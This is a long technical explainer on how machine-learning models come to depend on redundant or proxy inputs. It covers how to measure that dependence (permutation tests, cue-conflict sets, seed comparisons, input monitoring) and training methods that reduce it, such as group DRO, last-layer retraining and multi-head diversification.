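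Shuffling x₂ raises the total error to 1.84, the same as when x₂ becomes unrelated to income. Setting x₂ to its average in every case simulates a missing input and gives an error of 0.93. Neither test covers a reversal, which would raise the error to 3.67.

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, explain why the two kinds of test disagree. Shuffling measures how sensitive a model is to an input, and leave-one-out measures whether the task requires it. They show that in a linear regression with the correct weights, collinearity shrinks the leave-one-out score but does not affect the shuffling score of an input with a fixed variance.

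Permutation scores can still be too low when a model relies a little on each of many similar inputs. If ten copies of an input each have a weight of 0.1, shuffling one raises the error by 0.02, while shuffling all ten in the same order raises it by 2. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) proves that the more correlated inputs there are, the faster each one's score falls towards zero.

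*Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, an example in the documentation for the software library scikit-learn, shows the same problem in real data. A random forest diagnosed breast cancer with 97% accuracy, yet shuffling any single input lowered its accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. The example suggests keeping one input from each group of correlated inputs and training a new forest on those, which was also 97% accurate. The new forest's importance scores are easier to interpret, but they describe a different model that lacks the spare inputs.

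### Unrealistic cases and conditional shuffling

Shuffling can also make an input look too important. As Hooker and Mentch point out, shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also receives a person's sex would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model has no data on pregnant men, so its predictions for them depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

One simulation had ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked these two above three other inputs with the same true effect, and often above one whose effect was 20% larger. Linear models ranked them correctly. In a simpler test, only x₁ affected the label, but a forest's predictions also varied with x₂ wherever the two inputs disagreed. Shuffling x₂ therefore made it look important.

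*Conditional permutation* avoids most of the unrealistic cases. One way to do it, described in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), is to predict the input from the others and add a prediction error drawn at random from another case, which keeps the new value plausible given the other inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeated the ten-input simulation with restricted shuffling of this kind, and the scores moved closer to the true effects. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for scores that extrapolation has distorted, so developers can switch to the conditional version where necessary.

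However, conditional shuffling leaves the redundancy intact. Hooker and Mentch show that for linear models, conditional shuffling gives about twice the leave-one-out score. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that it can substantially underestimate importance when inputs are highly correlated. The table gives the rise in error for each method in example A.

| Method | x₁ (core) | x₂ (proxy) | Both together |
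|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and refit | 0.0004 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Shuffle conditionally | 0.0008 | 0.38 | 1.98 |
| Shuffle freely | 0.004 | 1.83 | 1.98 |

Conditional shuffling measures what an input adds while the correlations last. Testing what happens when they break requires free shuffling, because it gives the model combinations of inputs that never occurred in training but would occur after a break. If a forest responds to x₂ outside its training data, it really would make the errors that free shuffling reveals, except on combinations that can't occur at all. Only knowledge of the subject can identify those combinations.

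Running both is useful because a high free score with a much lower conditional score is a warning that the model relies heavily on an input that the others could largely replace. In a linear regression, the free score divided by the conditional score equals the variance inflation factor, which is 4.8 here.

Grouped shuffling measures how much the model uses the information that a set of inputs shares. Hooker and Mentch consider it most reliable to remove or shuffle pairs of inputs together and then refit the model, because the joint score can't be calculated from single-input scores.

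### Building a cue-conflict test set

Shuffling is easy when each input has its own column in a table. A network that reads images or text extracts its own inputs, so developers have to find or create cases in which those inputs disagree. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Name the core input and the suspected proxy, and decide which answer is right when they conflict.
2. Collect or create cases for every combination, including those in which the two agree.
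3. Check that each cue is recognisable in the finished cases.
4. Let the model choose among all its usual labels, and score its answers against each cue separately.
5. Repeat the test on several training runs.

The well-known shape and texture images fall short on the third step. Kim and colleagues report that the set was made from 160 images for shape but only 48 for texture. The replacement set has 6,000 images of 20 kinds of object, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. When 88 people classified images from both sets, their agreement about textures was 0.29 for the old set and 0.80 for the new one, where 1 is perfect agreement. Networks recognised 46% of the new shapes and 63% of the new textures. The score also gives partial credit when the right class comes second or third in a network's ranking, so it can detect a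 cue that the network uses only weakly.

A conflict test shows which cue a model follows in the cases tested, but not how well the model would do if it lost one of the cues. To measure that, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* suppressed one cue at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when the researchers destroyed local shape by cutting each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. People kept 76% on the shuffled images. A network may therefore follow texture in a conflict test and still depend more on local shape in ordinary images.

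If conflicts are rare, developers can search unlabelled data for cases where the two inputs disagree and label only those. About 100 cases are enough to measure accuracy to within ten percentage points. But cases from the same source as the training data may make the proxy look right. In example A, when the stated income is 1 and the score is 0, true income averages 0.04, because the disagreement usually comes from noise in the stated income. A model that follows the score passes this test and still fails after a break. Developers therefore need artificial cases, or cases from a setting where the relationship has already changed.

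One way to test whether a model depends on a redundancy is to change one cue and leave the rest of the case alone. If the change should not affect the answer, the case needs no new label. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this method a contrastive evaluation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They tested models that predict kidney injury from hospital records by shifting the recorded time of day and removing blood tests unrelated to the diagnosis. The models did worse, so they had relied partly on when and how staff ordered tests.

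Editing can introduce a new cue, such as the smeared borders in ALVINN's training images. Applying the same edits to cases where the cues agree shows how much of a drop in accuracy comes from the editing itself.

### Comparing models that differ only in random seed

A number called the *seed* determines a network's random initial weights and the random order of its training examples. Training the same network with several seeds shows whether the data and the training procedure determine which inputs it relies on. D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

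Fifty copies of the image-recognition network ResNet-50, trained with different random seeds, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

In one study, language models that were about equally accurate relied on gender to different degrees. Researchers trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 versions matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. To test for gender stereotypes, the researchers had each version compare a sentence about a doctor or another professional with the same sentence about a man or a woman. The correlation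 between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, so high accuracy did not require strong reliance on gender.

Many genetic variants are nearly collinear, so researchers who predict a trait from them usually keep one variant from each correlated cluster, much as scikit-learn suggests. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models of eye pressure, each with a different choice of variants. The models performed similarly on British data but varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between their performance on the two groups was only 0.135. Choosing variants by how well the model performed on British data was therefore close to choosing at random for the other group.

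If runs get different results on a stress test, a developer should test and choose individual models, because a good result for one run is weak evidence that another will do well. Similar results are less informative, because every run can fail in the same way. Refitting the regression in example A always gives the same weights, and every copy fails after the break. Networks that all learn the same easy shortcut will also get similar results. D'Amour and colleagues call such failures *structural*, meaning that the best model for the training data is wrong for the new setting. They distinguish these failures from underspecification, which is the only one of the two problems that comparing seeds can detect.

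### Monitoring relations among inputs

Many monitoring systems compare each input's current distribution with its distribution in training. That comparison would detect nothing in example A, because both inputs keep their averages and variances after the break and only the correlation between them falls, from 0.89 to 0. A sample of 20 applications would be enough to detect a fall that large, and about 90 would usually reveal a fall to 0.8.

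Sculley and colleagues recommend comparing the distribution of predictions with that of the labels, but this check would also be weak here. The average prediction and the average label both stay at 0, and the variance of the predictions falls only from 0.99 to 0.92, a drop that would take well over a thousand cases to detect. They also suggest repeating the comparison within subgroups, which works much better. Among applicants whose score is 1, the model would predict an income of about 0.95 on average, while the true average would be 0. However, this check can't be run until the labels arrive, as with the mortgage default models.

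Checking the inputs against one another requires no labels. Pairwise correlations are a start, but 81 inputs have 3,240 pairs, so some will appear to change by chance. Pairwise correlations can also miss a redundancy spread over many inputs. In the eleven-input data at α = 1, the eleventh input correlates at only 0.32 with each of the other ten, although together they predict it almost perfectly.

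A better check is to predict each important input from all the others, using a regression fitted to the training data, and monitor the size of the errors. In example A, the variance of the error in predicting x₂ from x₁ rises from 0.21 to 1.81 when the redundancy breaks. The check also works on single cases, so the system could send applications with large errors to a person. If the inputs are normally distributed, about 0.3% of applications would have an error of more than three standard deviations before the break, and about 31% would exceed that same threshold afterwards.

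An alarm means that a relationship has changed, which does not always harm the model. In example B, the least-squares model would be unaffected because it gives the proxy no weight. Permutation scores show which inputs the model relies on enough for a change to matter. A harmful change can also raise no alarm, because the inputs can keep their relation to one another while their relation to the label changes.

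Some changes in the label's meaning do show up in the inputs. In the subprime mortgage market, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained a growing share of the variation in interest rates. A lender who tracked that share could have seen before the loans defaulted that interest rates were adding less and less information beyond those two measures.

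## Training methods that reduce dependence on a redundancy

When a test shows that a model relies heavily on a proxy, developers can retrain it to spread its reliance across more inputs. They can delete inputs during training, train separate models on separate inputs, change the training examples, or train several different models and choose among them later. Most of these methods increase error when the old correlations hold, because the proxy is useful then, and most work better if developers know which input may fail.

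### Deleting inputs during training

A model that sometimes loses an input during training has to learn to predict without it. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, treat training as a game against an opponent that can set up to K inputs of each example to zero. The opponent always deletes the inputs that contribute most to the correct answer. The goal is to find the *minimax* weights, which have the lowest error after these worst-case deletions.

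Suppose the label is 1 or −1, the core input equals the label, and the proxy equals three times the label. A support vector machine, which finds the max-margin classifier, gives the two inputs weights of 0.1 and 0.3, so the core input contributes 0.1 of the required score of 1 and the proxy contributes 0.9. If the classifier must still reach a score of 1 after an opponent deletes either input, each input has to contribute 1 by itself, and the weights become 1 and 1/3. Losing the proxy then does no harm. If the proxy reverses, though, the two contributions cancel and the score is 0, so training against deletion only partly protects against reversal.

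Globerson and Roweis tested the minimax classifier on artificial data with 20 inputs, one of them much more informative than the rest. As they deleted that input from more of the test cases, a support vector machine's error rose, while the minimax classifier's stayed roughly constant. The minimax classifier also lost less accuracy on handwritten digits when they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. With 1,000 examples of 1,000 inputs each, it has to solve for about a million variables, compared with about 2,000 for a support vector machine.

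Deleting inputs at random during training takes less computation than the minimax method. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2014) deletes each input with a fixed probability. It calculates or approximates the average loss over all possible deletions instead of generating many altered copies of each example, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of examples. When half the pixels were missing from test images of digits, training with random deletion lowered the error by 40% to 60%, depending on the loss function. With the logistic loss, it beat the minimax method at every level of deletion.

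Van der Maaten and colleagues conclude that preparing for average deletions is better than preparing for the worst ones. Their test favoured that conclusion because it deleted pixels at random. They also tuned each method on images with the same share of missing pixels as the test images, which a developer would not know before the redundancy breaks.

Blanking can improve ordinary accuracy too. On product reviews, where few words indicate whether the reviewer liked the product, deleting 80% to 90% of the words worked best, reducing errors by up to 22%. Above 90%, errors rose sharply.

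Example A shows what random deletion does to a redundancy. Suppose developers set the score x₂ to zero in a random half of the training cases and leave the stated income x₁ alone. The normal equations become

1.25w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1
0.5w₁ + 0.505w₂ = 0.5

and the weights change from 0.04 and 0.95 to 0.67 and 0.33. The table gives the errors for several rates of deletion.

| Share of training cases without x₂ | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Ordinary error | Error if x₂ becomes unrelated |
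|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04, 0.95 | 0.0095 | 1.84 |
| 10% | 0.30, 0.69 | 0.028 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.78, 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| All (x₁ alone) | 0.80, 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Deleting the score from half the training cases makes the error 12 times larger while the redundancy holds, but reduces the error after it breaks by more than 80%. Deletion therefore lowers the average error only if the redundancy is broken in more than about 6% of the cases the model is used on.

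The errors also depend on which inputs the developers delete. If they delete each input independently in half the cases, and double the remaining values to keep the averages the same, this is equivalent to ridge regression with a penalty of 1 on inputs scaled to equal variance. The weights are 0.25 and 0.37, and the errors are 0.16 before the break and 0.71 after it. Both errors are higher than when they delete only the score.

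*Dropout* randomly deletes hidden units in a neural network. A network usually spreads an attribute such as the background over many units, so deleting some of them rarely removes the attribute completely. Dropout may therefore do little to make the network learn an alternative to that attribute.

### Training on separate groups of inputs

A strong input can't interfere with learning from a weak one if the two are used to train different models. In *feature bagging*, Sutton and colleagues divide the inputs into possibly overlapping groups, train one model on each group, and average the models. For ALVINN, one model would have learned from the ditch and another from the road edges.

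In example A, a regression on the stated income alone has a weight of 0.80, and one on the score alone has a weight of 0.99. Averaging their predictions halves both weights. The averaged prediction has an ordinary error of 0.053 and an error after the break of 0.65, about the same as from deleting the score in a fifth of the training cases.

Sutton and colleagues tested feature bagging on *named-entity recognition* (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text) and *chunking* (here, marking its noun phrases). They used conditional random fields, the counterpart of logistic regression for sequences of words. The F1 score combines the share of marked phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the model finds.

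| Task | One model with all inputs | Feature bagging |
|---|---|---|
| Named-entity recognition | 85.45 | 86.61 |
| Chunking | 94.34 | 94.77 |

The gains are small in absolute terms, but each closes about 8% of the gap to a perfect score. With the averaging method used in these tests, the bagged model is equivalent to a single model that uses the average of the separate models' weights. Ordinary training could have found those weights but did not, so the improvement came from how the models learned, not from a more flexible model. In the chunking task, lists of names and parts of speech improved accuracy only with bagging.

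The test sentences came from the same collections as the training sentences, so these scores measure ordinary accuracy, not robustness when the redundancy breaks. The method also depends on dividing the inputs into suitable groups. Sutton and colleagues chose two groups by hand, based on their experience with the data. If a strong input is in the same group as the weak ones it overshadows, the weak ones will still be undertrained.

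Voting provides a guarantee that averaging lacks, since one extreme value can dominate an average. Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features*, train each model on its own group of inputs and take the majority answer. If the groups don't overlap, a corrupted input can change only one vote. When nine models all give the right answer, corrupting any four inputs can't change the result.

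In recognising italic letters, 25 such models voting together had an error rate of about 6%. Mesterharm and colleagues calculated from the models' vote margins that the rate would be at most about 10% if any five of the 409 inputs were corrupted.

Splitting the inputs into groups increases error when they are not redundant. On census data, the error rose quickly with the number of groups even without corruption, so the researchers used only three groups. In an extreme case, the label depends on three inputs together, and none of them has a substitute. If there are 1,000 inputs, a model given a random selection needs about 800 of them to have an even chance of receiving all three.

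### Giving more weight to cases where inputs disagree

Developers can also leave the inputs unchanged and change the training cases. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, divides the training data into groups by label and proxy. If the label is landbird or waterbird and the proxy is a land or water background, there are four groups, one of which is waterbirds on land. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples.

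Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO, which trains a model to minimize its loss on the worst group, did not work reliably by itself. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves nothing to rebalance. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy on the worst group (blond men) was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. Group DRO helped much more when the researchers also stopped training early or penalized large weights far more strongly than usual.

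| Task and proxy | Standard training: average, worst group | Group DRO with early stopping: average, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Type of bird; background | 97.3%, 60.0% | 93.2%, 86.0% |
| Hair colour; gender | 94.8%, 41.1% | 91.8%, 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another; negation words | 82.5%, 65.7% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

On the bird photographs, the same strong penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3% under standard training but raised it from 76.9% to 84.6% under group DRO. When a network can't fit every example, standard training leaves the rare ones misclassified.

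Group DRO requires a label for the proxy in every training example, and each group needs at least a few examples. Only 56 of the 4,795 images in the bird data showed a waterbird on land.

These exceptions are useful because the bird is still visible in them and determines the label. In example A, cases where the inputs disagree usually reflect noise in the stated income. If all the variables are normally distributed, counting such cases more heavily in training changes nothing, because the same two weights give the best prediction for every combination of inputs.

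To correct the model in example A, developers need cases from after the break. With equal numbers of old and new cases, least squares gives weights of 0.75 and 0.12, with errors of 0.16 before the break and 0.22 after it. Group DRO on the same two groups would give weights of 0.8 and 0, so the model would use x₁ alone and have an error of 0.2 in both groups. Compared with least squares, this slightly lowers the error after the break but raises the error before it by more.

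### Retraining only the last layer

A network may rely weakly on a core input either because it never learned to extract that input or because it extracts it but gives it little weight in the final answer. Only the first problem requires retraining the whole network.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks that rely on the background still learn to recognise the object. They trained networks on bird photographs in which the background always matched the bird. On photographs with mixed backgrounds, accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, nearly as high as for a network trained on birds without backgrounds. The networks could recognise the birds, but their predictions followed the background when the two conflicted.

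These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and may have learned to recognise birds from it. The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on images that joined an easy picture to a harder one, as in the earlier experiments on simplicity bias. The easy picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the harder one was another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. They then tried to predict the harder picture's class from each network's last internal layer.

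When the easy picture (the proxy) matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the harder picture (the core input) could be read from the network almost as well as from one trained on it alone. When the match was perfect, the networks' own accuracy on the worst group fell to 0%. Harder pictures of digits and clothing could still be read from these networks, but pictures of cars and trucks were much less readable. A network therefore seems most likely to leave the core input unlearned when the proxy matches the label perfectly and is much simpler than the core input.

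This finding led to *deep feature reweighting*, a method that takes little compute. Developers train a network normally, discard its last layer, and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small set of cases in which every group is equally common. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy after standard training and after refitting the last layer.

| Task | Standard: average, worst group | New last layer: average, worst group |
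|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 98.1%, 74.9% | 94.2%, 92.9% |
| Hair colour | 95.3%, 46.9% | 91.3%, 88.3% |
| Contradiction between sentences | 82.8%, 65.9% | 82.1%, 74.7% |
| Toxic comments | 92.1%, 55.6% | 87.2%, 70.1% |

These results are close to the best group DRO results that Kirichenko and colleagues list, and the new layer takes only minutes to fit. The method still needs proxy labels for the small balanced set.

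A new last layer can only use what the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network rely more on shape by refitting its last layer on pictures without their original textures. In the cue-conflict test, the share of shape answers rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on such pictures raised the share of shape answers to 81.4%, with 60.3% accuracy on ordinary images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer refitting to medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to the proxy.

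### What a perfect redundancy leaves undetermined

A training method cannot give more weight to exceptions if the proxy matches the core input in every training case. Suppose a data set shows cows only on grass and camels only on sand. One developer wants a model that recognises the animal, and another wants one that recognises the terrain. Both have the same photographs in the same two classes, so a training procedure that receives only these data cannot return a different model to each developer. The same model cannot be right for both, because the correct answers differ for a photograph of a cow on sand. More photographs from the same source would not help, because they would fit both tasks equally well.

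Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, treat this as an extreme case of underspecification. They define the set of all models whose average loss under training conditions is below a small value ε. Both the animal model and the terrain model belong to this set.

When two cues always agree in the training data, the information about which one to use has to come from somewhere else. It could come from one labelled photograph of a cow on sand, an outline that marks the animal in a training image, or, for some language models, an instruction that names the intended attribute. It can also come from knowledge of how the data arose, such as a lender's knowledge that a score only happened to track income.

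When a redundancy is imperfect, the training data provides some basis for distinguishing between the inputs, but it doesn't necessarily favour the core input, as in example A.

### Training several models and choosing later

Developers who don't know during training which inputs will stay reliable can postpone choosing which to use. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) train many models at once and penalize them for relying on the same inputs. The penalty compares the models' gradients, which measure how much each output changes when an input changes slightly. For linear models, the gradients are just the weights, and the overlap between two models is the sum of the products of their corresponding weights. Two models that each give weights of 0.5 and 0.5 to a pair of duplicates have an overlap of 0.5. If one model uses only the first copy and the other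 only the second, the overlap is 0.

They tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and an animal or vehicle. Each picture predicted the label perfectly in training, but only one still matched it in each test. The table gives the best model's accuracy on each test.

| Training method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Animal or vehicle | Average |
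|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% | 62.7% |
| 32 models with dropout | 98.7% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 54.9% | 65.3% |
| 96 models with the new penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% | 78.5% |
| Training with only that picture informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% | 83.9% |

All the ordinary models relied on the digit, so training more of them from different random seeds produced no useful alternatives. Dropout hardly helped, and three other forms of regularisation did no better than ordinary training. The new penalty produced models that used each of the four pictures, though on the hardest pictures they still performed worse than a dedicated model could.

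These figures assume that someone knows which model to choose for each test. In practice, choosing requires a small set of cases in which the inputs disagree, or a person who inspects what each model relies on. The gains were also smaller on ordinary photographs. The best model's accuracy rose only from 64.9% to 67.1% on images of people doing familiar activities in unfamiliar places, such as climbing on ice instead of rock.

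Lee and colleagues use a single network with two output layers, called heads, and unlabelled cases from the new setting. Their method has two stages:

1. Both heads learn to predict the training labels. On the unlabelled cases, a penalty makes their answers as statistically independent of each other as possible.
2. The developers label a few of the cases on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets more of them right.

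In the first stage, making the heads' predictions independent pushes the heads towards different inputs. Making them merely disagree would not be enough, because both could still use the background, with one giving the opposite answer to the other.

When the background always matched the bird in the training photographs, the chosen head classified 82.4% of the worst group correctly. An ordinary pair of models reached 34.8%. Teney and colleagues' method reached 33.4%, although Lee and colleagues tested it with only two models and it was designed for many. Choosing the better of two ordinary models gave 36.0%, so most of the benefit came from the first stage. Lee and colleagues' method did better with four labelled cases than last-layer retraining did with 128.

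The two-head method also needs less information for tuning. A rival method, Just Train Twice, trains one network and then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. It does not need proxy labels for training, and it reached 86.7% on the worst group of the standard bird data when its settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy, which does require proxy labels. With settings chosen by average accuracy, it reached 62.5%, compared with 81.0% for the two-head method. On hair colour, the two-head method reached only 55.0% with either way of choosing settings, so its advantage is not general.

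The unlabelled data must include combinations of bird and background that were missing from the training data. If the background still matches the bird, the heads can give independent answers only by misclassifying many of the birds. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that these methods are highly sensitive to the mix of unlabelled data, and that each does well only near its own best mix. It also found that training more models did not solve the problem.

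### Removing the redundancy or keeping it in reserve

Researchers disagree about whether a redundancy is worth keeping. In *Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) argue for erasing redundant information from the training data. They filtered the CIFAR-10 images, keeping only the lower half of the frequencies in each direction. The filtered images look almost the same as the originals to a person.

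*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network trained on the original images classified about 93.0% of them correctly, but only 27.45% of images filtered to remove fine detail. A network trained on the filtered images did equally well on both kinds because it had never learned to use the fine detail, but its accuracy on the originals was about three percentage points lower than the first network's.

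There are good reasons to remove fine detail from CIFAR-10 images. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) cites evidence that much of the predictive detail in CIFAR-10 is *aliasing*, a false pattern that appears when software shrinks a picture and could change if the software used a different method. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives examples of images that a network classified correctly from the fine detail alone, which people can barely see, but misclassified without it.

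The same filter would be harmful in other tasks. In the photographs of fabrics and tissue that Şirin and colleagues used, fine texture was the core input and coarse shading was the shortcut. A filter also cannot remove every redundancy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues acknowledge that removing those involving object position, lighting and colour may require varied training images instead.

Mesterharm and colleagues take the opposite view, that redundancy lets a model keep working when an input fails. They suspect that methods that use as few inputs as possible are more vulnerable. If three sensors measure the same quantity and each fails independently in 1% of cases, a model that uses one sensor fails in 1% of cases, while a model that takes the median of the three readings fails only when at least two sensors do, in about 0.03% of cases. The benefit disappears if a single cause, such as a power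 cut, disables all three.

Removing a redundant input and keeping it as a reserve suit different failures. Removal is right when developers know which input is unreliable and the remaining inputs are good enough alone, as with aliasing. A reserve is right when any of several inputs might fail and nobody knows which, provided that training prevents the model from relying almost entirely on one of them. ALVINN came to depend on the ditch because its training data contained a redundancy and its training had no such safeguard.

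A network can also lose a fallback it has learned. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on two versions of CIFAR-10, one with only coarse information and one with only fine detail. It scored 57.29% on the fine version. After 30 more passes through the coarse version alone, that score fell to 10.01%, no better than chance with ten classes. It recovered to 59.11% after further training on both versions. To preserve a fallback, developers therefore have to keep training the network on cases that need it.

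If a monitoring system can detect the break, developers can avoid much of the trade-off. In example A, they could use both inputs while the score still follows the stated income, and switch to a model that uses only x₁ when it no longer does. The error would be 0.0095 before the break and 0.2 after it, except on cases that arrive after the break but before the system detects it.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

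Researchers still compare new methods with the older ones. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) treats group-robustness methods and retraining with known proxy labels as the upper limit for methods that must discover the proxy themselves, though it considers such labelling impractical. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) compares its method with 15 others, including group DRO and Just Train Twice.

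That study copies the other methods' results from their original papers where it can, which makes close rankings unreliable. On the bird photographs, worst-group accuracy under standard training was 60.0% in the group DRO study and 74.9% in the last-layer study. This 15-point gap is larger than the differences among the six special methods in the last-layer study, which scored between 86.7% and 92.9%. All six did far better than standard training, so the evidence that they help is stronger than the evidence that any one of them is best.

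One of the six methods discards training examples until every group is the same size. On the bird data, this leaves at most 224 of the 4,795 images, yet a pretrained network trained on them reached 89.1% on the worst group. On contradictions between sentences, the same method reached only 68.9%, three points above standard training. Discarding data is therefore a useful first attempt, but not a substitute for the other methods.

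*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared methods on three data sets. In one, the writing style of a digit predicted the digit during training, and this relation was reversed in the test. The two best methods improved on standard training by about 10%, and the others by 3% to 9%. One of the two combined rebalanced training data with a penalty on the statistical dependence between the core and shortcut parts of the network's representation. Changing both the data and the training procedure can therefore work well.

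Some proxies are hard to notice. Image-recognition networks can detect traces that cameras leave in photographs. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) studies these traces and proposes a way to correct for them after training. A person sorting photographs into groups by eye would miss such a proxy. But digital image files often record the camera model, so developers who think to check can get the group labels with little effort.
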